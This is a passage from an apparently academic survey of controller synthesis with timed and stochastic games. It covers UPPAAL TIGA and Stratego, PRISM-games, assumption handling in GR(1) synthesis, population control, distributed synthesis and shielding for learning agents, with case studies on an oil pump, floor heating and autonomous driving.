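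Zones can overlap, so the algorithm may process the same clock values several times, and a method that divides the values into the smallest distinguishable classes has a better worst-case bound. Cassez and colleagues tested zones on a model of a production cell, in which a robot with two arms carries plates to and from a press. The controller moves the robot, while the environment decides when plates arrive and how long the robot takes to rotate. The basic version ran out of memory with five plates on a computer with 3 GB. When the program discarded new zones that lay inside old ones, it solved the seven-plate model in 3,256 seconds. The time fell to 124 seconds when it also skipped zones it had fully decided and sent information about losing states backwards.

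By 2007 the algorithm was part of the UPPAAL 4.0 framework for verifying timed automata. Behrmann and colleagues reported that this version ran more than 1,000 times faster than the 2005 prototype on large examples. For the example above, a user enters the query "control: A<> A.Goal" to request a strategy under which every run eventually reaches Goal. TIGA returns such a strategy or, if none exists, one that the environment can use to prevent the controller from winning. Users can also play against the computed strategy in a simulator.

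### An oil pump at HYDAC

In *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* (2009), Cassez, Jessen and colleagues used TIGA on an industrial test case supplied by the company HYDAC Electronic. The task was to control a pump that feeds oil into an accumulator, a vessel in which gas keeps the oil under pressure. A machine draws 14.2 litres from the accumulator in each 20-second cycle: 1.2 litres per second from second 2 to 4 and again from 8 to 10, 2.5 from 10 to 12, 1.7 from 14 to 16, and 0.5 from 16 to 18. While the machine is drawing oil, the actual rate may differ from these figures by up to 0.1 litres per second, so the total can be off by as much as one litre per cycle.

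The controller can only switch the pump on and off, with at least two seconds between switches. It must always keep the amount of oil in the accumulator between 4.9 and 25.1 litres. Within these bounds, it should keep the amount as low as possible, because more oil means higher pressure, which makes the pump use more energy and wears out the machine. The pump delivers 2.2 litres per second, less than the machine's peak demand of 2.5, so the controller has to build up a reserve before second 10.

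HYDAC had already considered two controllers. The Bang-Bang controller starts the pump when the oil falls to a set level and stops it when the oil reaches a higher one, ignoring the machine's cycle. The Smart controller, a C program of 400 lines, measures the oil every 10 milliseconds and uses the record of one cycle to plan the switching times for the next. HYDAC's engineers had seen no unsafe behaviour in simulation but had not managed to verify the controller.

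#### The game

TIGA can't handle a full model, which would need a continuously changing oil level as well as clocks. Cassez and colleagues therefore modelled a single cycle, with volumes in steps of 0.1 litres and time in steps of one second or half a second. They let the controller start the pump at most twice per cycle and measure the oil level only at the beginning.

The model treats fluctuations in the machine's consumption as moves of the environment, but tracks only the oil volume expected without them. If the environment changed the oil level at each step, the controller would learn of each fluctuation immediately, because TIGA's players see the whole state of the game. The real controller can't do this. After *s* seconds of consumption, the true volume may be up to 0.1 × *s* litres above or below the expected volume. Whenever a deviation of that size could take the volume out of bounds,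 the environment may move to a location called "bad", and the controller loses. A winning strategy has to keep the expected volume far enough from the bounds that this move is never available.

To extend the result from one cycle to any number, the researchers looked for a stable interval of starting volumes. From any volume in this interval, the controller can finish the cycle inside it, at least a safety margin from either end, and so can repeat the procedure indefinitely. With half-second steps and a margin of 0.4 litres, the best stable interval ran from 5.1 to 8.9 litres, so each cycle had to end between 5.5 and 8.5 litres. The resulting controller has 14 short plans, each giving the switching times for one range of starting volumes. The researchers chose the plans by searching for the lowest total volume for which TIGA still found a winning strategy.

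#### Checking the controller

Winning this game does not prove that the real pump is safe. Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Timed Controller Synthesis* that rounding time and volume changes both players' options, so the game is neither stricter nor more lenient than the continuous system. They therefore checked the 14 plans with PHAVer, a verification tool for systems with continuously changing quantities. They allowed for every fluctuation up to 0.1 litres per second, errors of 0.06 litres in measuring the oil, and errors of 0.01 seconds in switching the pump.

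All 14 plans passed. The volume stayed between 4.97 and 11.85 litres, and every cycle ended with between 5.34 and 8.70 litres. Some cycles ended outside the game's target of 5.5 to 8.5, but all ended within the stable interval, as the margin was meant to ensure.

PHAVer also confirmed that the Bang-Bang controller is safe. It could not handle the full Smart controller, so the researchers tested a simplified version with the fixed switching times that the controller settles into when there are no fluctuations. With fluctuations, this version could leave the safe range after four cycles, since fixed times can't correct accumulating errors. The full Smart controller adjusts its times every cycle, so the simplified version's failure doesn't prove that the full controller is unsafe, but it remains unverified.

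#### Oil volumes

To compare performance, the researchers simulated 200 seconds of operation with random fluctuations, starting with 8.3 litres of oil. They measured oil volume, not the energy used.

| Controller | Mean volume (litres) | Result of the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Bang-Bang | 13.45 | safe |
| Smart | 11.16 | full version not verifiable; simplified version unsafe |
| TIGA, half-second steps, margin 0.4 | 7.64 | safe |
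| TIGA, half-second steps, margin 0.1 | 7.44 | no detailed results given |

The lowest figure is 33% below the Smart controller's and 45% below the Bang-Bang controller's. The paper emphasises these percentages, but its detailed safety results are for the controller with the larger margin, whose volume is about 32% and 43% lower. The comparison also slightly favours TIGA, because its controllers received the machine's cycle in advance, whereas the Smart controller has to learn it. Even so, the verified controller has a safety proof and a much lower oil volume than either alternative.

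Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues returned to the pump in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis* (2018) with a method that needs no rounding. They pointed out that the earlier study had required a separate verification step and a laborious manual search for good oil levels. Their controllers, which also allowed for fluctuations, kept an average of 6.00 and 6.62 litres of oil in simulation. Part of the improvement probably comes from their models, which relaxed the two-second wait between switches and allowed more starts per cycle.

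When Bacci and colleagues assumed that the machine's consumption was exactly known, the same two designs needed only 5.41 and 5.79 litres. Protecting against fluctuations therefore took 0.6 to 0.8 litres more oil, but it makes the controller safe under any pattern of fluctuations within the limits, including patterns that a simulation might never produce.

Like the rain in the dam game, the machine has no goals. It follows a fixed cycle whatever the pump does, so the controller misses no chance to cooperate by treating it as an opponent. The fluctuations are also small and have known limits, so the controller gives up little by preparing for the worst case.

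### The tool today

TIGA is no longer released separately, and the last standalone version on UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page dates from 2014. Its functions are now part of UPPAAL 5, which came out on 21 June 2023, according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*. The feature list for UPPAAL 5 includes controller synthesis, ordinary verification, performance estimates from simulation, and the learning methods of UPPAAL Stratego, which improve a strategy's average performance. The program is free only for academic use.

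Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions*, made TIGA almost ten times faster by enlarging zones during the search. They also extended the method to more than two players, using a logic that can express whether a group of players has a joint strategy that works against everyone else. In their three-player example, player III can't force the system into its goal alone, because player I can wait until a clock passes 3 and then move to a location where the system may stay forever. Players I and III can force it together. An experimental version of UPPAAL with this logic appeared in July 2026.

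TIGA's original algorithm covers reachability and safety objectives, but not parity objectives. In *A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (2025), Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues presented an algorithm for parity objectives and a prototype built on UPPAAL's zone library. They also changed the rules for how the players' timed moves interact, because they found some consequences of an earlier version counterintuitive for controller synthesis.

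## Cost and probability in two-sided games: UPPAAL Stratego and PRISM-games

The Bang-Bang controller and TIGA's controller for HYDAC's oil pump both passed the safety check, but TIGA's kept far less oil in the accumulator. They are equally good under the safety objective alone, since every controller that stays within the bounds wins. An engineer needs a measure of cost to choose between them. Probabilities usually matter too, because all safe controllers may have the same worst-case cost even when their average costs differ a lot. The programs UPPAAL Stratego and PRISM-games add costs and probabilities to two-sided games.

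### Safe first, then cheap

According to UPPAAL, Stratego combines three older parts: TIGA's synthesis of winning strategies, a program that estimates probabilities by simulating a model many times, and a set of learning methods. One of its standard examples is about a traveller who wants a fast journey but must not be late. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a commuter has to reach work within 60 minutes. Cycling takes 45 minutes. The train takes only 20, but the commuter doesn't know how long the wait for it will be.

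Stratego first solves a game against an adversary, who may send the train at any moment or never. This gives the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every move after which the commuter can still meet the deadline, whatever the adversary does. Before minute 15, the commuter may keep waiting or leave by bike. At minute 15, if no train has come, the commuter must cycle, because the ride takes 45 minutes and the deadline is minute 60. The strategy only specifies which moves are permitted, and every safe plan chooses from them.

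Safety games have a least restrictive controller of this kind, but reachability games without a deadline generally do not. For example, a commuter who only has to arrive eventually can let any finite number of trains pass, but not all of them. Any limit on that number can be raised and the commuter will still arrive, so no limit is the least restrictive. A deadline removes the problem because "never be late" is a safety objective.

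The second step replaces the adversary with a stochastic environment, one that moves by chance. Suppose the train is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 minutes. In the third step, Stratego simulates many journeys, choosing among the permitted moves and gradually favouring those that led to short journeys. This is a form of reinforcement learning. In this small example, one can also work out the answer by hand. If the commuter gives up on the train after *w* minutes, the journey takes

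45 − *w*/4 − *w*²/40

minutes on average. That is 45 minutes for leaving by bike at once and about 35.6 for waiting the full 15 minutes, so the best safe plan is to wait as long as the safe strategy allows.

Finally, Stratego evaluates the learned plan by simulation. With 1,000 simulated journeys, the measured average would lie within about 0.9 minutes of the true average 95% of the time.

In the model, the commuter is guaranteed to arrive on time, even if the train never comes, because the learning step could only choose permitted moves. The average of 35.6 minutes is an estimate that depends on the assumption about when trains arrive. Stratego does not prove that it has learned the safe plan with the lowest average time, and poor learning would make the journey slower, though still within the deadline.

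Without the first step, an optimiser would find a faster plan. In the stochastic model the train always comes within 20 minutes, so the commuter could wait for it and arrive after 30 minutes on average. But if the train is cancelled, a commuter who waits 20 minutes and then cycles arrives 5 minutes late. Guaranteeing arrival on time adds 5.6 minutes to the average journey. UPPAAL's result for the original example is similar. The train is the safe and fast option, but the traveller occasionally has to go back for a bike.

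UPPAAL's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* applies the same method to a car that must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Stratego first synthesises a safe controller and then optimises it for maximum progress. The order matters because the car can make faster progress by following more closely, so if safety were only one term in the cost function, a learned controller could give up some safety for speed.

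### Heating an eleven-room house

A team at Aalborg University and Seluxit, a Danish home-automation company, developed the floor-heating controller from the CASSTING project. *Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating* (Lux and Srba, 2018) describes the house, which has 11 rooms. Each room has a hot-water loop with a valve, a wireless sensor that reports the temperature every 15 minutes, and a target temperature chosen by the user. The controller opens and closes the valves to keep the rooms as close as possible to their targets.

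The house already had a bang-bang controller, which opened a room's valve when the room was below its target temperature and closed it otherwise. It ignored the weather, the heat that passes between rooms, and the limited water pressure. When too many valves were open, the water circulated only through the shortest pipes, so the living room, which has the longest loop and mattered most to the owner, got none. The valves are all in one room, so the pipes to distant rooms also warm the rooms they pass under. Open doors also let heat through, but the house has no door sensors, so a controller can only infer which doors are open from how the temperatures change.

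The Aalborg team modelled the house as a game in which the controller sets the valves every 15 minutes and the environment opens and closes doors at random. Differential equations describe how the temperatures change between these moves. The controller tries to minimise discomfort, which the team measured by squaring the difference between each room's temperature and its target, multiplying by the room's importance, and adding up the results over time. No temperature counts as a loss, so Stratego doesn't need to compute a safe strategy first. This application uses only Stratego's learning and simulation, and all the results are estimates.

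Eleven valves have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible settings. Over two 15-minute periods, there are more than four million combinations, and over the 288 periods in three days, the number of combinations has 954 digits. The best choice also depends on the temperatures, which vary continuously, so a complete strategy would have to cover infinitely many situations. When the team used Stratego to compute a long-term strategy, the result had sensible settings for the first two periods and then left the heating off.

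The team therefore computed the strategy while the system was running. Every 15 minutes, the program takes the latest temperatures and the weather forecast, learns a strategy for the next three 15-minute periods, uses it for the first, and starts again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The learning has to finish before the next setting is due. In a test with a single room, each computation took 4 to 8 seconds, and the results over three days were close to those of the best strategy computed in advance.

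For the whole house, even three periods were too many, so the team split the valves into a group of five and a group of six. The program first learns settings for valves 1 to 5, assuming that a bang-bang controller operates the others. It then keeps that strategy fixed and learns settings for valves 6 to 11. Each period now involves a choice among 32 settings and another among 64, instead of one among 2,048. The available water pressure is divided between the two halves of the house according to their discomfort. The combined settings may not be the best possible, because each half is optimised with the other fixed.

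To find out how much this shortcut loses, the team compared it with a brute-force controller that tries all 2,048 settings but looks only one period ahead. That search took more than 170 seconds, and the same search two periods ahead would take about four days. In simulations of all 11 rooms, Stratego was about ten times faster than brute force and gave similar comfort. It did slightly worse when the house had to warm up quickly after a holiday or stay warm in a cold winter, because looking further ahead helps little when most rooms need more heat. It did slightly better in mild weather. On a spring day when the outdoor temperature rose above the indoor targets, it closed the valves well before the other controllers.

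In *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, Agesen, Larsen and colleagues then connected Stratego to Seluxit's hardware and compared it with the company's bang-bang controller. They used real valves and a simulated house. Target temperatures changed during the day. In the bathrooms, for example, they rose from 20 to 22 °C at 7 o'clock. The researchers used weather recorded in five cities between 29 January and 2 February 2016, but gave Stratego only forecasts.

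| Weather | Reduction in discomfort | Reduction in hot water used |
|---|---|---|
| Aalborg | 43% | 10% |
| Anadyr | 37% | 2% |
| Ankara | 41% | 10% |
| Minneapolis | 44% | 12% |
| Murmansk | 52% | 6% |

Discomfort is a sum of squares, so these percentages overstate the change in temperature. The typical distance from the target fell by about 21% to 31%. Part of this improvement came from Stratego having the targets in advance, so it could start warming the bathrooms before 7 o'clock, whereas the old bang-bang controller reacted only once they were too cold. A simpler controller with the same timetable might have achieved some of the same improvement. The water savings were a side effect, because Stratego's controller optimised only comfort.

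Stratego still reduced discomfort by between 36% and 52% when Agesen and colleagues randomly changed the heat-exchange constants in its model of the house by up to 20%. This matters because nobody knows these constants precisely for a real house.

Later studies made cost part of the objective. A house with an electric heat pump can save money by storing heat when electricity is cheap, which requires planning around prices as well as the weather. *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control Using UPPAAL Stratego* reports heating costs up to 33% lower in a virtual house. Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues (2023) reached savings of up to 39% at comparable comfort in *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego*.

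More recently, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues, in *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, moved from single houses to six apartments in northern Denmark that share a 10-kilowatt heat pump and a 200-litre hot-water tank. They fitted a thermal model to a year of sensor data from the occupied building, treating each apartment as one unit because its rooms usually had similar temperatures. Stratego then chose among 11 power levels for the heat pump, using weather forecasts and the next day's electricity prices. It cut energy costs by 43% compared with the building's existing controller, which adjusts the heating to the weather, while maintaining comfort. Some of that saving can come from buying electricity at cheaper times, so electricity use did not necessarily fall by 43%. The researchers recommend refitting the thermal model regularly because a building's behaviour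 changes over time.

The apartments in this building compete for the hot water in the tank, but a single controller decides how much heat to produce. The residents' habits are part of the controller's model, but the residents are not players.

### Stochastic games with two coalitions

In the heating studies, everything the controller doesn't control is random. Some systems also have opponents. A robot's wheels may slip with a known probability, while another robot may block its path on purpose. A turn-based stochastic game can represent both. As in the earlier games on graphs, each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action, but the action now determines a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state.

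PRISM-games computes strategies for such games. It extends PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models that researchers in CASSTING used for their study of houses with solar panels. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017), in *PRISM-games*, illustrate it with three robots that move around a grid of six squares. The robots take turns, and obstacles may prevent a robot from going where it intended. A user might check the following property:

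`<<robot1>> P>=0.75 [ !"hazard1" U<=10 "goal1A" ]`

The formula means that, whatever robots 2 and 3 do, robot 1 has a strategy that gives it at least a 0.75 probability of reaching goal A within ten steps without entering a hazard first. The double angle brackets contain the coalition, the players who work together. P is the probability, the exclamation mark means "not", and U means "until". If the user writes `Pmax=?` instead of `P>=0.75`, PRISM-games computes the highest probability that the coalition can guarantee.

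To check such a property, PRISM-games turns the game into a coalition game with two players. One controls the states of the coalition's members, and the other controls the states of everyone else. In the formal definition in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016), the quantifiers come in the same order as for a winning strategy.

The program finds this probability by value iteration. Suppose robot 1 can take a short route, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8, to a hazard with probability 0.1, and back to the start with probability 0.1. It can also take a long route past robot 2. That route leads to the goal with probability 0.95 if robot 2 keeps clear and 0.6 if robot 2 gets in the way, and otherwise to the hazard. Robot 1 can't leave the hazard once it is there.

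The goal state starts with a value of 1 and every other state with 0. In each round, a coalition state gets the highest value among its actions, and an opponent state gets the lowest. An action's value is the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If robot 1 is alone in its coalition, robot 2's state gets 0.6, the lower of 0.6 and 0.95. The start state's value is 0.8 after one round, 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 after two and 0.888 after three, and approaches 8/9, about 0.889. Robot 1 should therefore take the short route.

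If robots 1 and 2 form a coalition, the value of robot 2's state becomes 0.95. The long route is then better, and the value of the start is also 0.95. For such objectives, both sides have optimal strategies that are positional and deterministic.

The program stops when the values barely change from one round to the next, but they may still be far from the true values. If a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.0001 per attempt and can try as often as it likes, it will eventually succeed with probability 1. But value iteration raises the estimate by only about 0.0001 per round, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would stop almost immediately. For reachability, the estimates rise towards the true value, so apart from rounding errors, the coalition can guarantee at least the probability that the program reports.

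Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured running times on a model of households that share a small electricity grid. PRISM-games took 62 seconds for five households (about 744,000 states) and 1,055 seconds for seven households (6.2 million states). The seven-household model was close to the largest it could handle. Each additional household makes the model much larger, but the number of players does not affect the time needed to solve a game of a given size, because the program always reduces the game to two sides. The analysis also exposed a weakness in the protocol the households were meant to follow, which the researchers corrected by making uncooperative behaviour less attractive.

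Version 3.0 of PRISM-games added concurrent games and the computation of equilibria. PRISM's website gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy for winning a round before the opponent does is to choose each move with probability 1/3. This guarantees a 1/2 probability of success, while a pure strategy can't guarantee any chance of winning because the opponent could always choose the move that beats it.

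### Driving with three objectives

A controller often has several objectives that conflict. Suppose a car has one strategy that reaches the destination safely with probability 0.9 on roads with an expected quality of 4, and another that does so with probability 0.8 on roads with an expected quality of 5. It may be impossible to guarantee 0.9 and 5 together. A combination of values is Pareto optimal if no strategy can improve one value without making another worse. The car can also achieve 0.85 and 4.5, halfway between the two strategies' values, by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose a strategy.

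PRISM-games can approximate the set of Pareto-optimal combinations. It again uses value iteration, but each state has a set of achievable combinations instead of a single number.

| Who decides in the state | One objective | Several objectives |
|---|---|---|
| the coalition | highest value among the next states | every combination achievable in some next state, and all mixtures of these |
| the opponents | lowest value | only combinations achievable in every next state |
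| chance | weighted average | weighted averages of combinations, one from each next state |

With several objectives, the games are no longer determined: there may be a target that the controller can't guarantee even though no single strategy of the environment prevents it. If the controller updates its memory deterministically, it may also need infinite memory to achieve a given target. Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, avoid this by updating the memory at random. Their controller stores the combination of values it still has to achieve. After each step, it draws a new combination from the corner points of the next state's set, with probabilities chosen so that the average is high enough.

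Chen and colleagues tested the method in 2013 on a driving problem inspired by the Urban Challenge, a 2007 DARPA competition for autonomous cars. They used OpenStreetMap maps of two English villages. Each road has up to two randomly selected hazards, and the environment chooses which one the car meets. The car then chooses a reaction, and each reaction has its own probability of an accident. If the car avoids an accident, it chooses the next road.

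| Hazard | Possible reactions and probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brake 1%, change lane 3%, honk 4% |
| Traffic jam | honk 1%, make a U-turn 2% |
| Obstacle | change lane 2%, make a U-turn 2% |

A reaction that doesn't suit the road, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road, counts as a traffic violation and ends the trip. The method requires a game that ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. The driving model meets this condition because a car that kept driving around the village would eventually have an accident.

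The car had to reach its destination with probability at least 0.7, avoid accidents with probability at least 0.7, and collect an expected road quality of at least 6. Chen and colleagues computed strategies that guarantee all three targets in both villages, however the environment chooses the hazards. The model of Charlton-on-Otmoor had 43 road segments and 501 states, and the model of Islip had 125 segments and 1,527 states. The researchers also evaluated the strategies against an environment that chose hazards at random, to show which roads the car would use.

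In Islip, the car sometimes took roads that did not lead to the destination. Chen and colleagues explain that the car only has to arrive with probability 0.7, so it can trade some chance of arriving for better roads. Their quality measure also encourages detours, because it multiplies each road's quality by its length and so gives longer trips a higher total. An engineer who wanted a smooth ride would have to use the average quality per kilometre instead.

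The targets are also much too low for a real car, partly because accidents are so common in the model. By its formula, a 100-metre road has at least one hazard about 62% of the time, and even with the best reactions, the car has an accident on about one such road in 120. The target for avoiding accidents also adds little to the target for arriving, because an accident ends the trip. A car that reaches the last road has had no accident before it, so only an accident on that road could make a difference. The study shows that the method can handle a real street map with conflicting objectives, but it gives little evidence of how safely a synthesised controller could drive.

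Computing strategies for multiple objectives can take a long time. In the 2017 measurements by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, PRISM-games needed 2,603 seconds for Charlton-on-Otmoor, more than twice as long as for the grid model with 6.2 million states and a single objective. The sets of achievable combinations can gain many corner points with each iteration, so the program limits their number by rounding the points down. This may lose some achievable combinations but never adds unachievable ones.

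Larger systems can be split into parts, as in the heating study, but here with a guarantee for the whole system. If one component's controller ensures property A, and another's ensures B as long as A holds, then under certain technical conditions the combined system satisfies B. Researchers used this rule for an aircraft's power network, where controllers operate switches between generators that may fail and the circuits they supply. In the larger version, each of the two components had 24,744 states, and PRISM-games found strategies in 3,325 and 2,377 seconds. A single model of both could have up to 612 million states, about a hundred times more than the program could handle. Splitting the system may miss some combinations that a joint controller could achieve, but any combination found this way is achievable.

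## What the adversarial model misses when there are several agents

The zero-sum analysis in PRISM-games divides the households on a shared grid into a coalition and everyone else acting together against it, but few households behave like that. In *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games*, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2020) object that a system often has several components with separate purposes, and that its environment usually has an objective of its own that isn't simply the opposite of the system's.

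### The argument for leaving two-player games

The argument has three premises:

1. The other agents have goals of their own.
2. Treating them as a single enemy is sound. A controller that wins against the enemy also succeeds against the real agents.
3. Treating them as a single enemy is incomplete. Some specifications have no winning strategy, even though the other agents would let the controller succeed while they pursued their own goals.

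If all three hold, an algorithm that looks only for winning strategies will sometimes report that no controller exists when a good one does.

Soundness follows from the definition of a winning strategy, which meets its objective Ω against every strategy τ of the opponent. The real agents' combined behaviour is one of these strategies, whatever their reasons for acting.

The two-step example shows how the adversarial model is incomplete. Player 1 has no winning strategy, because an adversarial player 2 would answer Go with Refuse. But player 2 also misses its own goal if it refuses. If player 2 wants a payoff of 1, it will answer Go with Help, and both players will succeed.

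In *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) call the fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction" and say it can lead to overcautious controllers even when a solution exists. Suppose Stop gave player 1 a payoff of ½ instead of 0. The value of the game for player 1 would then be ½, which player 1 could secure by stopping, although Go would give a payoff of 1 with a self-interested partner.

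One objection is that real components don't always pursue the goals the model gives them. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, point out that engineers can't be certain that handwritten components are correct. They recommend scepticism about assumptions that involve human operators or the physical world, and note that even a perfect implementation suffers occasional hardware errors. If a bug or an attacker makes player 2 choose Refuse, Go fails.

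An engineer can also misjudge a goal. In the variant with Exploit, player 2 gets 1 from either Help or Exploit, so an engineer who knows only that it wants 1 can't predict which it will choose. If Exploit paid player 2 slightly more than Help, a self-interested player 2 would choose Exploit, and player 1 couldn't succeed, as the pessimistic analysis concludes. Bloem and colleagues note that methods based on rationality usually assume that all the agents' goals and their rationality are common knowledge.

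A worst-case guarantee requires no assumptions about the other agents' motives. If Stop has a payoff of ½, Go has the higher expected payoff only if player 2 helps with probability above ½. Choosing Go therefore requires an estimate of that probability, while choosing Stop for its guaranteed payoff does not.

These objections show that the solutions the adversarial model misses depend on information about the other agents, which may be wrong. For a dam that could flood a valley, it may be worth accepting a lower payoff to avoid relying on that information. But when no winning strategy exists, the adversarial model yields no controller, and the engineer has to change the system, weaken the specification or assume something about the other agents.

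### Assumptions that the controller can break

An engineer can keep the two-player game by writing down an assumption A about how the other agents will behave. The specification then becomes A → G, as in GR(1), where G is the controller's guarantee. The controller can satisfy this implication without achieving G by making A false, as the robot does when it blocks a door.

In the two-step example, let A mean that player 2 reaches its goal and G that player 1 reaches its own. Brenguier and colleagues call a strategy that guarantees A → G "winning under hypothesis". Go is such a strategy, because Help makes both A and G true and Refuse makes A false. Stop is another, because it prevents player 2 from reaching its goal, so an algorithm could return either one. If player 2 can also choose Exploit, Go no longer qualifies, because Exploit makes A true and G false. The only strategy left is Stop,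 under which neither player reaches its goal.

Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the controller must answer every request with a grant in the next step. The specification assumes that clients make infinitely many requests, but that no client repeats a request before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification. After the first request, the clients must wait forever for a grant, so they can't make infinitely many requests, and the assumption fails.

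Synthesis tools do return such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze three cells wide and two cells high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. It can't do this if the other robot parks in the middle, so the specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners.

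For this problem, the GR(1) synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the controlled robot waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the controlled robot wins without doing its job. If the other robot doesn't set off immediately, the controlled robot parks in the middle column instead.

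Majumdar and colleagues also require a strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after every finite history the strategy allows, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions. In the maze, this rules out both kinds of parking, and the two robots take turns in the middle column. The algorithm nests four fixed-point computations (repeated updates of a set of states until nothing changes), while ordinary GR(1) synthesis nests three, but their worst-case running times grow at the same rate.

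Adding another temporal formula to the specification would not have the same effect, because a formula is evaluated on one run at a time. A strategy is non-conflicting only if other continuations remain possible, including ones the environment never chooses.

Even a non-conflicting controller depends on the other robot using the opportunities it gets. If that robot breaks down in the middle column, the controlled robot can't reach both of its corners either. The implication A → G requires nothing of the controller once A has failed. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system could serve none of them and still meet its specification.

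A written assumption also fixes in advance how the other agents will behave, but if they have goals, their best behaviour may depend on what the controller does.

### One controller for a whole population

If all the agents respond to the same commands, one controller may be able to direct them together. *Controlling a Population* (Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from experiments on yeast, in which researchers inject a sorbitol solution into the liquid around the cells and observe their fluorescence under a microscope. All the cells get the same treatment but react differently.

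In the mathematical version, each of *m* agents is a copy of the same finite automaton. At every step, the controller chooses one action for all of them, and an opponent then chooses each agent's next state from those the automaton allows. The controller sees every agent's state and wins if all the agents are in a target state at the same time. The population control problem is to decide whether the controller can win for every *m*.

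A simplified example shows why the number of agents matters. The controller's first action sends each agent into one of three rooms, chosen by the opponent. The controller then has three exit actions. Exit 1 traps any agent in room 1 and moves the others to the target, and exits 2 and 3 do the same for rooms 2 and 3. With one or two agents, at least one room is empty, so the controller wins by using that room's exit. With three or more, the opponent can put an agent in every room, so the controller loses because every exit traps at least one agent.

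In this example, trying populations of one, two and three gives the answer. In general, the largest population the controller can handle may be doubly exponential in the number of states of the automaton, so trying each size in turn could take far too long. Bertrand and colleagues instead translate the problem into a single parity game that covers all population sizes. They prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

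When the answer is yes, the algorithm produces one strategy that works for any number of agents *m* and does not need to count how many are in each state. The strategy may still take a long time to carry out, because for certain automata with *n* states, every strategy needs at least *m*<sup>(*n* − 2)/2</sup> steps in the worst case. With 10 states and 100 agents, that is 100⁴, or 100 million steps.

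Population control suits yeast because the cells are modelled as identical and have no goals that the controller could use. The opponent who chooses the cells' reactions is still a pure adversary, so if the agents did have goals, the method would miss the same solutions as any other two-player model. It also needs a controller that observes and commands every agent, which competing dam companies would probably not accept.

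### Controllers that see different things

Agents that share a goal may still be unable to share one controller, because each sees only part of the system. The natural approach is to synthesise a separate controller for each agent so that together they meet a common specification. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, even for LTL specifications and two processes that can't communicate.

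A specification for two processes can force them to simulate an arbitrary computer program. The environment signals each process when to start printing the successive states of the program's computation, and neither process can observe when the other started. If they started together, the specification requires their outputs to match. If one started a single state later, the specification requires their outputs to differ by exactly one step of the program. Since neither process can distinguish these cases, both must print the true computation to be sure of meeting the specification. If the specification also forbids the printed computation from halting, suitable controllers exist exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

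The problem becomes decidable if the processes stand in a line and information flows in only one direction, as Kupferman and Vardi (2001) explain in *Synthesizing Distributed Systems*. But no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005) show in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that synthesis is undecidable for an architecture if and only if it contains an information fork, in which two processes receive information from the environment and neither can work out what the other knows. A program can check for a fork in time proportional to *n*²*v*, for *n* processes and *v* variables.

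Synthesis can be undecidable even when the processes communicate. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) considers two processes that send each other everything they know in every round. The links may lose messages, but at least one message arrives each round. Synthesis is still undecidable, because a process may not know whether its latest message arrived. Bollig and colleagues also study the case where a finite automaton can describe the possible patterns of lost messages. They prove that synthesis is then decidable exactly when, after any sequence of rounds, the two processes can agree on a common value within a fixed number of further rounds. They checked these results with the proof assistant Lean.

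Berwanger's *Coordinating Controllers* traces the undecidability to coordination failures within a coalition. It therefore drops the assumption that the controllers' designers cooperate and uses a weaker, non-cooperative criterion. This approach finds fewer solutions, but an algorithm can always decide whether one exists.

The difficulty generally remains when agents have separate goals. According to Bloem and colleagues, for most kinds of equilibrium studied by 2014, it was also undecidable whether one exists when players have partial information. Limited information is therefore a separate problem from conflicting goals, and a method that handles one may fail on the other.

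### Shields for learning agents

Some distributed systems are much easier to handle because each agent needs only a few guarantees about how the others behave. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses such guarantees to keep learning agents safe. A shield blocks unsafe actions and leaves the other choices to the agent, like the permissive safe strategy that Stratego computes before learning. Each agent has its own shield, which uses only what that agent can observe.

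The first test used a line of cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and a learning agent drives each of the others. Once per second, each agent observes its car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, then chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Every such distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

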